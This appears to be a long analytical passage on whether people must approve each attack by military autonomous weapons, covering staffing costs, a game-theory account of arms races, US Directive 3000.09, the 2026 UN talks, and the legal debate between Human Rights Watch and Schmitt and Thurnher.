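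A white paper from the same centre, JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), is more cautious about uncrewed aircraft. It says their behaviour must remain interpretable and aligned with the mission, and recommends software that can explain its decisions. A commander who cannot tell why an aircraft has proposed a target has little basis for approving or rejecting it. The paper also recommends shorter kill chains (the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result), run with a human either in the loop or on the loop. Only a human in the loop has to understand the proposal before the attack can happen. A commander on the loop who is still trying to understand it when the time runs out has in effect approved it, because the attack goes ahead unless the commander stops it.

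There is a good case for dropping human approval when waiting would be disastrous and the target is easy to recognise, as with a missile about to hit a ship. Elsewhere, if the approval step is useless, that is at least as good a reason to improve it as to remove it. Even a careless reviewer limits the damage from a software fault, because one person spending 20 seconds on each target can approve at most 180 attacks an hour, while drones that need no approval can attack as fast as they find targets. If the software keeps selecting school buses by mistake, the reviewer may also notice after a dozen.

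In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) says the most pressing ethical danger is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. A nominal approval makes this easy, since the commander can blame the software and the software's makers can point to the commander's signature. Removing the approval would at least end the pretence that the commander had judged each attack, but the commander would still have to answer for sending the weapon.

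In TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield*, the Estonian computer scientist Tanel Tammet says that when people are formally part of a decision but have no time to intervene, they can either keep continuous control or largely give it up. He does not mention the option of giving them more time.

People who favour this option think attacks should be slowed enough for someone to judge them. Much of the reasoning comes from *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment*, published by CIGI, a Canadian think tank. It warns that when recommendations come faster than people can question them, judgement becomes a matter of procedure, and that a military advantage is not the same as a better decision.

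If a sound decision about a building takes five minutes instead of 30 seconds, seven reviewers can make 84 decisions an hour instead of 840. The 100 drones would still produce 600 requests, so the commander would have to send fewer drones, find more reviewers or leave most of the possible targets unattacked. Some of those targets would be empty buildings, but others might be launchers that are later used in an attack.

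Nobody can say what pace is slow enough for human approval until someone decides how much a reviewer must know. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet when a decision is based on an AI recommendation and takes less than 90 seconds from start to finish.

Reviewers can decide on the most urgent targets first. A launcher raising its missile may leave them only a minute, while a bridge will still be there after an hour's discussion. Drones can also be programmed to wait when too many attacks are awaiting approval. A small drone with 20 minutes of battery left can circle for five minutes and still have 15 for the attack. If nobody has answered after those five minutes, it can return with its warhead.

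## Crew shortages, cost and military competition

Even if people could always respond in time and radio links never failed, armed forces would still have too few trained operators, and drones would still be cheap compared with the people who run them. These two problems are mostly reasons to automate flying and driving. Fear of a rival that lets its weapons attack without human approval is a more direct argument for full autonomy.

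### The staff behind one Reaper

A Reaper has no crew aboard, but it takes many people to keep one over the same area day and night. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the number at about 170 for one Reaper or Predator patrol. That figure is old, since the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) breaks a 24-hour patrol down by role, and its numbers add up to 212:

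| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Flying and aiming (pilots and sensor operators) | 28 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Analysing video and signals | 42 |
| Leadership, coordination and weapons tactics | 65 |

Ten of the pilots share one seat at mission control. Missions can last more than 20 hours, so crews work in three shifts and fly for at most eight hours each, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force RPA Pilots Facing Intense Ops Tempo, Long Road to Dwell* explains. They also need days off and training. The patrol has four aircraft because some are on their way out or back, or under repair.

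A fleet of 1,000 Reapers could therefore keep up about 250 patrols, with 42,500 to 53,000 staff. Keeping 1,000 in the air at all times would take 4,000 aircraft and 170,000 to 212,000 people, more than half the size of the active-duty US Air Force. In 2016 the Air Force flew 60 patrols a day, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

No air force could staff 1,000 patrols this way. But pilots and sensor operators make up only 13 per cent of the 212 people, and a Reaper that chose its own targets would still need mechanics. Flight autonomy has already reduced the number of crews needed. Reapers used to need a launch and recovery crew at every location, but automatic take-off and landing changed that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This could save up to eight people per patrol without affecting who decides to fire.

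If software did all the flying, few people would be needed to approve attacks. In the earlier example, seven reviewers could handle 100 drones that each proposed a target every ten minutes, so 1,000 drones would need 70 reviewers at a time. If filling each seat around the clock takes ten people, as it does for a Reaper pilot's seat, that makes 700 people. This is less than half a per cent of 170,000, so removing the reviewers would barely reduce the shortage.

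The shortage of drone crews has fluctuated. In 2019 the Air Force had nearly all the drone pilots it needed for the first time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* (2019). A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, reported a critical shortage of pilots and sensor operators (The Washington Times, 2020).

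### Operators in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone operators often work within range of Russian artillery and drones. When an operator is killed or wounded, the army loses skills that take time to teach.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, launched a project called Army of Robots in September 2026 to replace infantry with machines. Its website calls for "full autonomy" instead of more people at the front, but the launch video says people will control the robots from a safe distance, as NDTV's *In 'Avengers* (2026) reports. Such remote control would be enough to protect the operators. Ukraine's current ground robots almost always have a human operator, usually connected through Starlink, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026).

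Remote control protects operators but does not increase their number. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day. If one operator can run two missions a day, 400 operators could have run them all. Fedorov wants tens of thousands of robots at $10,000 to $20,000 each (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*). At that rate of two missions per operator, 30,000 robots making one trip a day each would need 15,000 operators. Software that can drive a robot along a supply route would reduce that number, and carrying ammunition or a wounded soldier involves no decision to attack.

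### What an approval costs

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to field more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). That is at most $5,500 per drone. Assuming that pay, training and housing for a trained American operator cost $150,000 a year, employing one operator for a year costs as much as 27 drones.

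An operator who costs $150,000 a year and works 1,800 hours costs about $83 an hour, so a 30-second approval costs about 70 cents, or $7 if the operator is idle nine-tenths of the time. A crew of three who spend 20 minutes flying one drone cost about $83. These costs are small compared with the price of the drone, let alone the harm from a wrong attack.

The time it takes to train people is a bigger problem than their cost. An army that loses its operators in the first week of a war may not have new ones for months, even if factories keep producing drones. It could reduce that risk by making the drones easy enough for a soldier to fly after a few days' training.

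Uncrewed ships could bring larger savings. Klare (2019) reports in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that some naval analysts think a navy could buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one modern destroyer. Sea Hunter, an early example, is a 40-metre American ship designed to search for submarines for months without a crew. It is also designed to report what it finds to people ashore, so it can save the cost of a crew without choosing what to attack.

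### American drones in mass

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. Some observers expected early on that it would speed up a decision on full autonomy, as the title *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggests. Replicator reportedly had hundreds of systems rather than thousands by its August 2025 deadline.

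Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would receive about $54 billion for 2027 under a Pentagon request, up from roughly $226 million before, according to Inside Government Contracts. Congress had not yet approved the money when the group became part of a new task force under Special Operations Command in October 2026 (UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*).

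Deliveries have been much smaller than planned. By June 2026 Drone Dominance had bought 30,000 drones, but the Pentagon had only just accepted the first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more. According to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), the Pentagon also sent US forces in the Middle East $782 million of equipment during 2026: more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. More than nine-tenths of these items were counter-drone systems.

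A new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced new career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, which suggests the Pentagon expects to need many of them (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November gives the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces while "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on each fight than the United States does (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement does not specify who approves an attack.

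Officials who run tests have been clearer that a human decides when to fire. In October 2026, four ground robots at Fort Knox searched for a simulated enemy and fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. DARPA's Jason Gregory said the movement and detection were autonomous, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The US Army also required human authorisation for a counter-drone turret tested at Fort Bragg, and Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes human decisions as central to the Army's approach. These statements describe tests, and commanders could choose differently in a war.

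### When dropping approval pays

The competitive argument is that a state must drop human approval of attacks if its rival does. Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each decide whether a person must approve every attack by their combat drones. A scores 0 if both keep approval. If only A drops it, A gains 3 points from faster attacks. If only B drops it, A loses 4 points. If both drop it, neither gains a speed advantage.

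Dropping approval also has costs. Let E be the harm to A from its own drones' mistakes, and W the extra risk of a wider war when both sides' weapons attack by themselves. A's scores are then:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0 | −4 |
| A drops approval | 3 − E | −E − W |

A does better by dropping approval, whatever B does, if E is less than 3 and E + W is less than 4. If E and W are both 1, for example, dropping approval gives A a score of 2 instead of 0 when B keeps approval, and −2 instead of −4 when B drops it. If B faces the same scores, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop approval and score −2, although both would have scored 0 by keeping it.

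Other values of E and W lead to different choices:

| E | W | A's better choice if B keeps approval | A's better choice if B drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Drop | Drop |
| 3.5 | 0 | Keep | Drop |
| 1 | 3.5 | Drop | Keep |
| 4 | 1 | Keep | Keep |

When E is 3.5 and W is 0, A wants to do whatever B does. Each state would keep approval if it could trust the other to keep it too, which is one reason some governments want a treaty. When E is 4 and W is 1, A should keep approval even if B has dropped it, because mistakes by A's own drones would hurt A more than B's advantage in speed would.

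These scores are invented, so the argument depends on the real ones. To estimate E, suppose a swarm correctly marks 80 enemy vehicles and wrongly marks 20 civilian or friendly ones. Reviewers catch 18 of the 20 mistakes, but they work so slowly that 20 enemy vehicles escape. The swarm then makes 60 correct attacks and 2 wrong ones with approval, compared with 80 correct and 20 wrong without it. Dropping approval adds 20 correct attacks and 18 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong attack is less than about 1.1 times the benefit of a correct one. Few commanders would accept that if the wrong attacks might hit their own troops. If the targets were incoming missiles and slow reviewers let most of them through, the same calculation would favour automatic fire.

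An enemy can also raise E on purpose. Suppose it sets out 50 plywood vehicles that the software would mistake for real ones but a human reviewer would not. A swarm that attacks everything it marks would then waste 50 of its 150 attacks on them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that deception and electronic warfare can make reliance on autonomy a weakness. It also doubts that human supervisors would reliably notice the software's mistakes. That would make human approval less valuable, but it would not make the software better.

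The risk of a wider war could be very large between nuclear powers. Klare imagines American drone ships closing in on a submarine armed with nuclear missiles, whose captain might launch them for fear of losing them. Requiring a human to approve each torpedo would at least give someone a chance to stop an attack, but it would not remove the danger, since merely following the submarine could cause panic.

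A state can also make different choices for different weapons and change them later. According to Breaking Defense (2024), Bullfrog, a gun that shoots down drones, can have one mode with a human in the loop and another with full autonomy. A state with such weapons can require human approval for most attacks and use automatic fire only where waiting would be disastrous. Preparing the autonomous mode is less risky than relying on it, though it makes switching to full autonomy easier in a crisis.

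### The case for a race, and its critics

The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls the likely result of this competition an "arms race to autonomy", in which each side's faster weapons put pressure on the other to remove people from its own decisions. Robert Work, US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, expected authoritarian rivals to be more willing to delegate to machines because they trust their own people less. He also asked how the United States should respond if an enemy's machines made faster but worse decisions. In the example above, this is the case where B gains speed but has a high E, and copying B could be a mistake.

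In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) accept that the pressure is real but treat it as a reason for arms control. They worry that two opposing forces of autonomous weapons could react to each other in unplanned ways and escalate before a person could intervene. This risk makes W large, but it does not necessarily restrain either state, since a government may underestimate the risk or expect to win quickly.

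*When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) examines both speed and the loss of human control. A state that expects to lose a fast war may feel pressure to strike first or give its weapons more autonomy, but armed forces also have good reason to avoid weapons they cannot control. Horowitz stresses how uncertain the capabilities of autonomous weapons are. This uncertainty may make a state hesitate because its own software is untested, or hurry because it fears that its rival's is better.

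A recent version of the competitive argument applies only to decisions where speed matters most. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says human review can be a safeguard but also a structural disadvantage against an opponent that does without it. Its evidence comes mainly from cyber security, where attackers now exploit some newly disclosed software flaws within a day. This evidence does not show how much a minute's delay matters when a drone is following a truck. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* calls the belief that the side with the most advanced AI will dominate "techno-determinist". That criticism is fair if those who hold the belief ignore errors, but it does not show that the faster side would lose.

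Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that if robots replace soldiers, an attacker loses fewer people and may find it politically easier to start a war. This could be true, but it is not specific to full autonomy, because a robot spares the attacker's soldiers just as well when an operator in another country approves every shot.

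### Why commanders want a person involved

A commander answers for what a weapon does, whether or not a person approved the attack. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, which favours autonomy, says so and recommends cheap machines that crews can lose during thousands of training runs. It would let a commander order machines to find and destroy targets in an area when the enemy is strong and no civilians are present, conditions that exclude much of the ground in most wars.

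Predictability has practical value even when nobody raises a moral objection. If friendly troops are due to enter a valley at ten o'clock but the plan changes and they go in at half past nine, human reviewers who must approve each attack can refuse them all from half past nine onwards. A fully autonomous drone without a link will keep to the original time. The same problem arises if a ceasefire begins early or an enemy unit surrenders, because the state cannot call off the drone.

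In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, Schwencke (2026) argues that the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one", meaning it does not rest on morality alone. The friendly troops in the valley show why he may be right. But a weapon with a human on the loop is still fully autonomous, so his position does not rule out full autonomy.

INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that commanders should remain able to intervene or stop an action, because current systems cannot reliably interpret intent. It supports giving software more freedom to sort intelligence. A mistaken label on a map can do harm, but someone may still correct it before anyone fires.

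Soldiers do not all agree on how much of this control to keep. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his service in an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, asks the Pentagon to rethink how it discusses human involvement, and looks at when and where autonomous weapons would be useful. He considers missions to attack critical targets, to protect, and to keep an enemy out of an area. In the last two, commanders can often set clear limits on where a weapon fires, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

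### Whether any state has followed a rival

There seems to be no documented case of a state dropping human approval because a rival had done so. According to Klare, the US Congressional Research Service considered it "possible if not likely" in 2018 that the United States would do this if enemy weapons made a human in the loop impractical. Eight years later, American officials still describe human approval as part of their tests. They may be freer to drop it than this suggests, because US policy has never required a human in the loop, as War on the Rocks points out.

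Russia's V2U attack drone is the closest any state has come to dropping human approval for attacks, but jamming explains this at least as well as military competition does. Ukraine has not clearly done the same. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) says the war in Ukraine has left the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that ground robots nearly always have operators, or with CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which says every drone, ground robot and uncrewed boat depends on a continuous link to an operator. The CSIS claim is also too strong, since drones with terminal guidance can finish an attack after the link fails.

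The Army of Robots website comes closer to giving a competitive motive, citing Russia's speed in copying technology as a reason for full autonomy. But the website describes a plan, and copying technology is not the same as dropping human approval.

Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Ships' guns that can fire automatically, such as Phalanx, spread because missiles left crews too little time to react. A navy would have needed them even if its rivals' guns had all required human approval to fire.

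A state that stopped requiring human approval for its drones' attacks would have little reason to announce it. If the change were only a software setting, a rival might not find out until it captured a drone and took it apart, as Ukrainian specialists did with the V2U.

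## What laws and policies require of human control

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack, and US policy doesn't either. A government could therefore let a combat jet attack without human approval even if requiring approval wouldn't make the jet less effective. The existing rules mostly cover how a state tests a weapon, who authorises it and what commanders must consider before using it.

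### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 edition. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on what the armed forces may develop. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones.

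The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

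Judgement in this sense is also broader than control. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the phrase means that people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. An officer who orders a jet to attack any missile launcher in a valley before midnight has exercised some judgement. Whether it was enough depends on what the officer knew about the valley and how well the software distinguishes launchers from trucks.

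Other requirements are more specific. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need displays they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

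### Senior review and exemptions

A fully autonomous weapon normally has to pass a senior review before formal development and another before the armed forces field it. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American officer, must approve it each time. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, calls the process "incredibly rigorous". The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch wants the Defense Department to limit these waivers and be open about its reviews.

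The following weapons do not need a senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode designed for full autonomy.
- Weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. This covers Phalanx and Patriot.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions.
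- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. It would apparently cover an uncrewed jet that fires a small interceptor at an incoming missile while an operator supervises, which is also where the case for automatic fire is strongest. If the jet loses its link to the operator, nobody is supervising it and the exemption no longer applies.

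The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. A modern version of CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo at passing submarines, might therefore need no senior review, even though it would select its own targets for months.

Under the directive, an FQ-44 that can fire only at aircraft its pilot has approved is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It would need that review if a software update let it attack any fighter that crossed a certain line. The update would be easy to make, but the directive does not allow it unless three officials approve.

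The boundary between the two categories is also uncertain. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. The answer determines whether the weapon needs a senior review, so manufacturers have a reason to interpret "group" broadly.

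### When the link fails

The directive's 2012 edition explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing their link. The current edition's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because a drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has a fully autonomous mode and must go through the review for autonomous weapons. The directive therefore allows this response to jamming, the most aggressive one open to designers, but only with approval.

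### The claim about lethal decisions

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the new edition does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Many people believe the directive is stricter. At the 2026 conference where Lieutenant Colonel Borger described how collaborative combat aircraft would work, he cited it as requiring humans to remain in control of lethal decisions, according to Aerospace America. That is wrong if it means a person must approve each target.

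Borger is right in a weaker sense if control of a lethal decision means only that someone has to decide to use the weapon and answer for that decision. But an officer who sends a drone to attack whatever launchers it finds would also have control in this sense.

Borger's statement seems to describe accurately how the Air Force intends to operate its new jets. But the Air Force's promise to leave weapon release to a human operator is much stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could withdraw that promise without violating the directive if the senior officials agreed.

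### Changes in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update must keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum does not state whether a person must approve an attack. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there seems to have been no public announcement of a new edition, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

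The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the doctrine's account, humans initiate actions today, but AI will later initiate them while people monitor. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any.

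This is the competitive argument in an official document, although the word "may" leaves the matter open and a chapter on the future does not authorise anything. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx can do both in its automatic mode, but the official may not have counted its older software as AI. Readers can learn little from such assurances unless the terms are defined.

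Suppliers can also try to limit how the armed forces use their software. Just Security notes that in February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, were in dispute over issues including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum names no company, but it requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable or block an AI system the armed forces depend on. With some exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Suppliers would now find it harder to enforce limits stricter than the directive's.

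### Britain, China and Russia

British policy resembles the American directive. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. That life cycle includes design, testing and the decision to deploy, so the phrase does not guarantee that anyone watches the attack. The ministry argues against always requiring real-time supervision because, for example, a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles may have to open fire faster than a person can react.

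In 2018 China said it supported banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to operate without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An uncrewed jet that chooses its own targets but can be shut off would not meet this definition. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems with similar features and regulating the rest.

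Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. One of its definitions for the UN talks covers uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. Read literally, this definition might exclude a drone that destroys itself in the attack, such as the V2U.

All three governments can therefore endorse human control and still field weapons with full autonomy as defined here, so comparing their statements shows little about what their aircraft will do.

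### The UN talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

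Diplomats had already told Reuters in September that American and Russian opposition put an agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Before the treaty's five-yearly review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening formal negotiations. These could start from the elements of a possible agreement that a group of government experts had set out. In a video message to the conference, Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

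The proposal failed when, after overnight talks that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible agreement by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the result to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. The United States did not support binding rules either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically.

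More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's coverage. Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one. That is notable for a country whose drones fly under some of the heaviest jamming in the world, and it suggests that Kyiv does not consider unrestricted full autonomy essential to its defence. (It may also expect that a treaty would leave it plenty of room.)

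Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. If a state drops human approval because it fears a rival, a treaty that the rival has not joined does little to reassure it.

A treaty would not necessarily require a person to approve every attack either, and its advocates now ask for less. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

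### The case for prohibition

The law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could use it within these rules, for example because nobody can aim it at a particular military target. For any other weapon, whether its use is lawful depends on the circumstances of each attack.

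*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law. Telling a fighter from a civilian often requires understanding what people intend. The report gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise the fear and the game, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires similar judgement, and Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone can program it in advance for every situation.

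The report also argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing, because the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer may not have foreseen the error. It therefore calls for a ban on developing, producing and using such weapons. On this view, military advantage does not justify them, because military necessity does not permit attacks that the law forbids. A later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), extends the argument to policing and other uses outside war.

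The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, makes a narrower proposal. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. It wants other autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians, with limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and with supervision that allows someone to step in. In a statement on the November talks, it contrasted "unpredictable" autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

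### Schmitt and Thurnher's reply

In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), military law specialists Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher responded to the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They expected that combat might become too fast for human operators, which would give armed forces strong reasons to want such weapons. Separately, they argued that the weapons are not unlawful in themselves, because even crude software could attack lawfully in some places, such as a remote desert containing only enemy tanks or a stretch of open sea containing only warships, though using the same weapon in a town could be a crime.

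They also reject the idea that nobody would be responsible. The person who programs the weapon and the person who decides to send it can both be held responsible for what they knew and what they should have checked.

Neither Human Rights Watch nor Schmitt and Thurnher think that military usefulness excuses an unlawful attack, and both sides would condemn sending a drone that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded street. They disagree about when a human has to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch thinks someone must judge the particular target at the time of the attack, because nobody deciding earlier can foresee what the weapon will encounter. Schmitt and Thurnher think a commander can sometimes make the necessary judgement before launch, if the circumstances are simple and stable enough.

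They also disagree about what to do while the technology is uncertain. *Losing Humanity* calls for a ban before armies come to depend on these weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher want lawyers to judge each weapon and each use, partly because future software might be better than soldiers at avoiding harm to civilians.

The Red Cross's proposal lies between these positions, as a few examples show:

| Fully autonomous attack | Red Cross proposal | Schmitt and Thurnher's approach |
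|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun fires at incoming missiles | Allowed within limits | Lawful if the crew takes care over what else is nearby |
| Drone attacks radars in an empty desert for one hour | Allowed within limits | Lawful |
| Jet attacks launchers in a valley with 40 civilian trucks | Not allowed, because civilians are present | Depends on the error rate and the expected harm |
| Drone attacks soldiers on a remote ridge | Prohibited, because it targets people | Could be lawful if there are no civilians and the drone can recognise surrender |

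Schmitt and Thurnher have the stronger argument on the narrow legal point. One lawful use is enough to show that a weapon isn't unlawful in itself, and attacking the radar in the desert seems to be one. But this establishes much less than advocates of full autonomy need. Combat jets can quickly fly beyond the area their commander knows, and few wars are fought only in deserts. The Red Cross also doesn't have to show that every attack it wants to prohibit is already illegal, since it is asking states to make new law.

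The duty to take precautions may restrict full autonomy even without a treaty. If a commander can choose between two ways of attacking that offer similar military advantage, the law generally requires the one that endangers fewer civilians. Suppose an FQ-44 needs 40 seconds to reach a firing position and its pilot can check the target in 25. The check then causes no delay and might reveal that the target is an airliner. A commander who removed it would risk civilian lives without gaining any military advantage. If the check took 70 seconds and the delay let a bomber through, the commander would have a much better legal case for skipping it.
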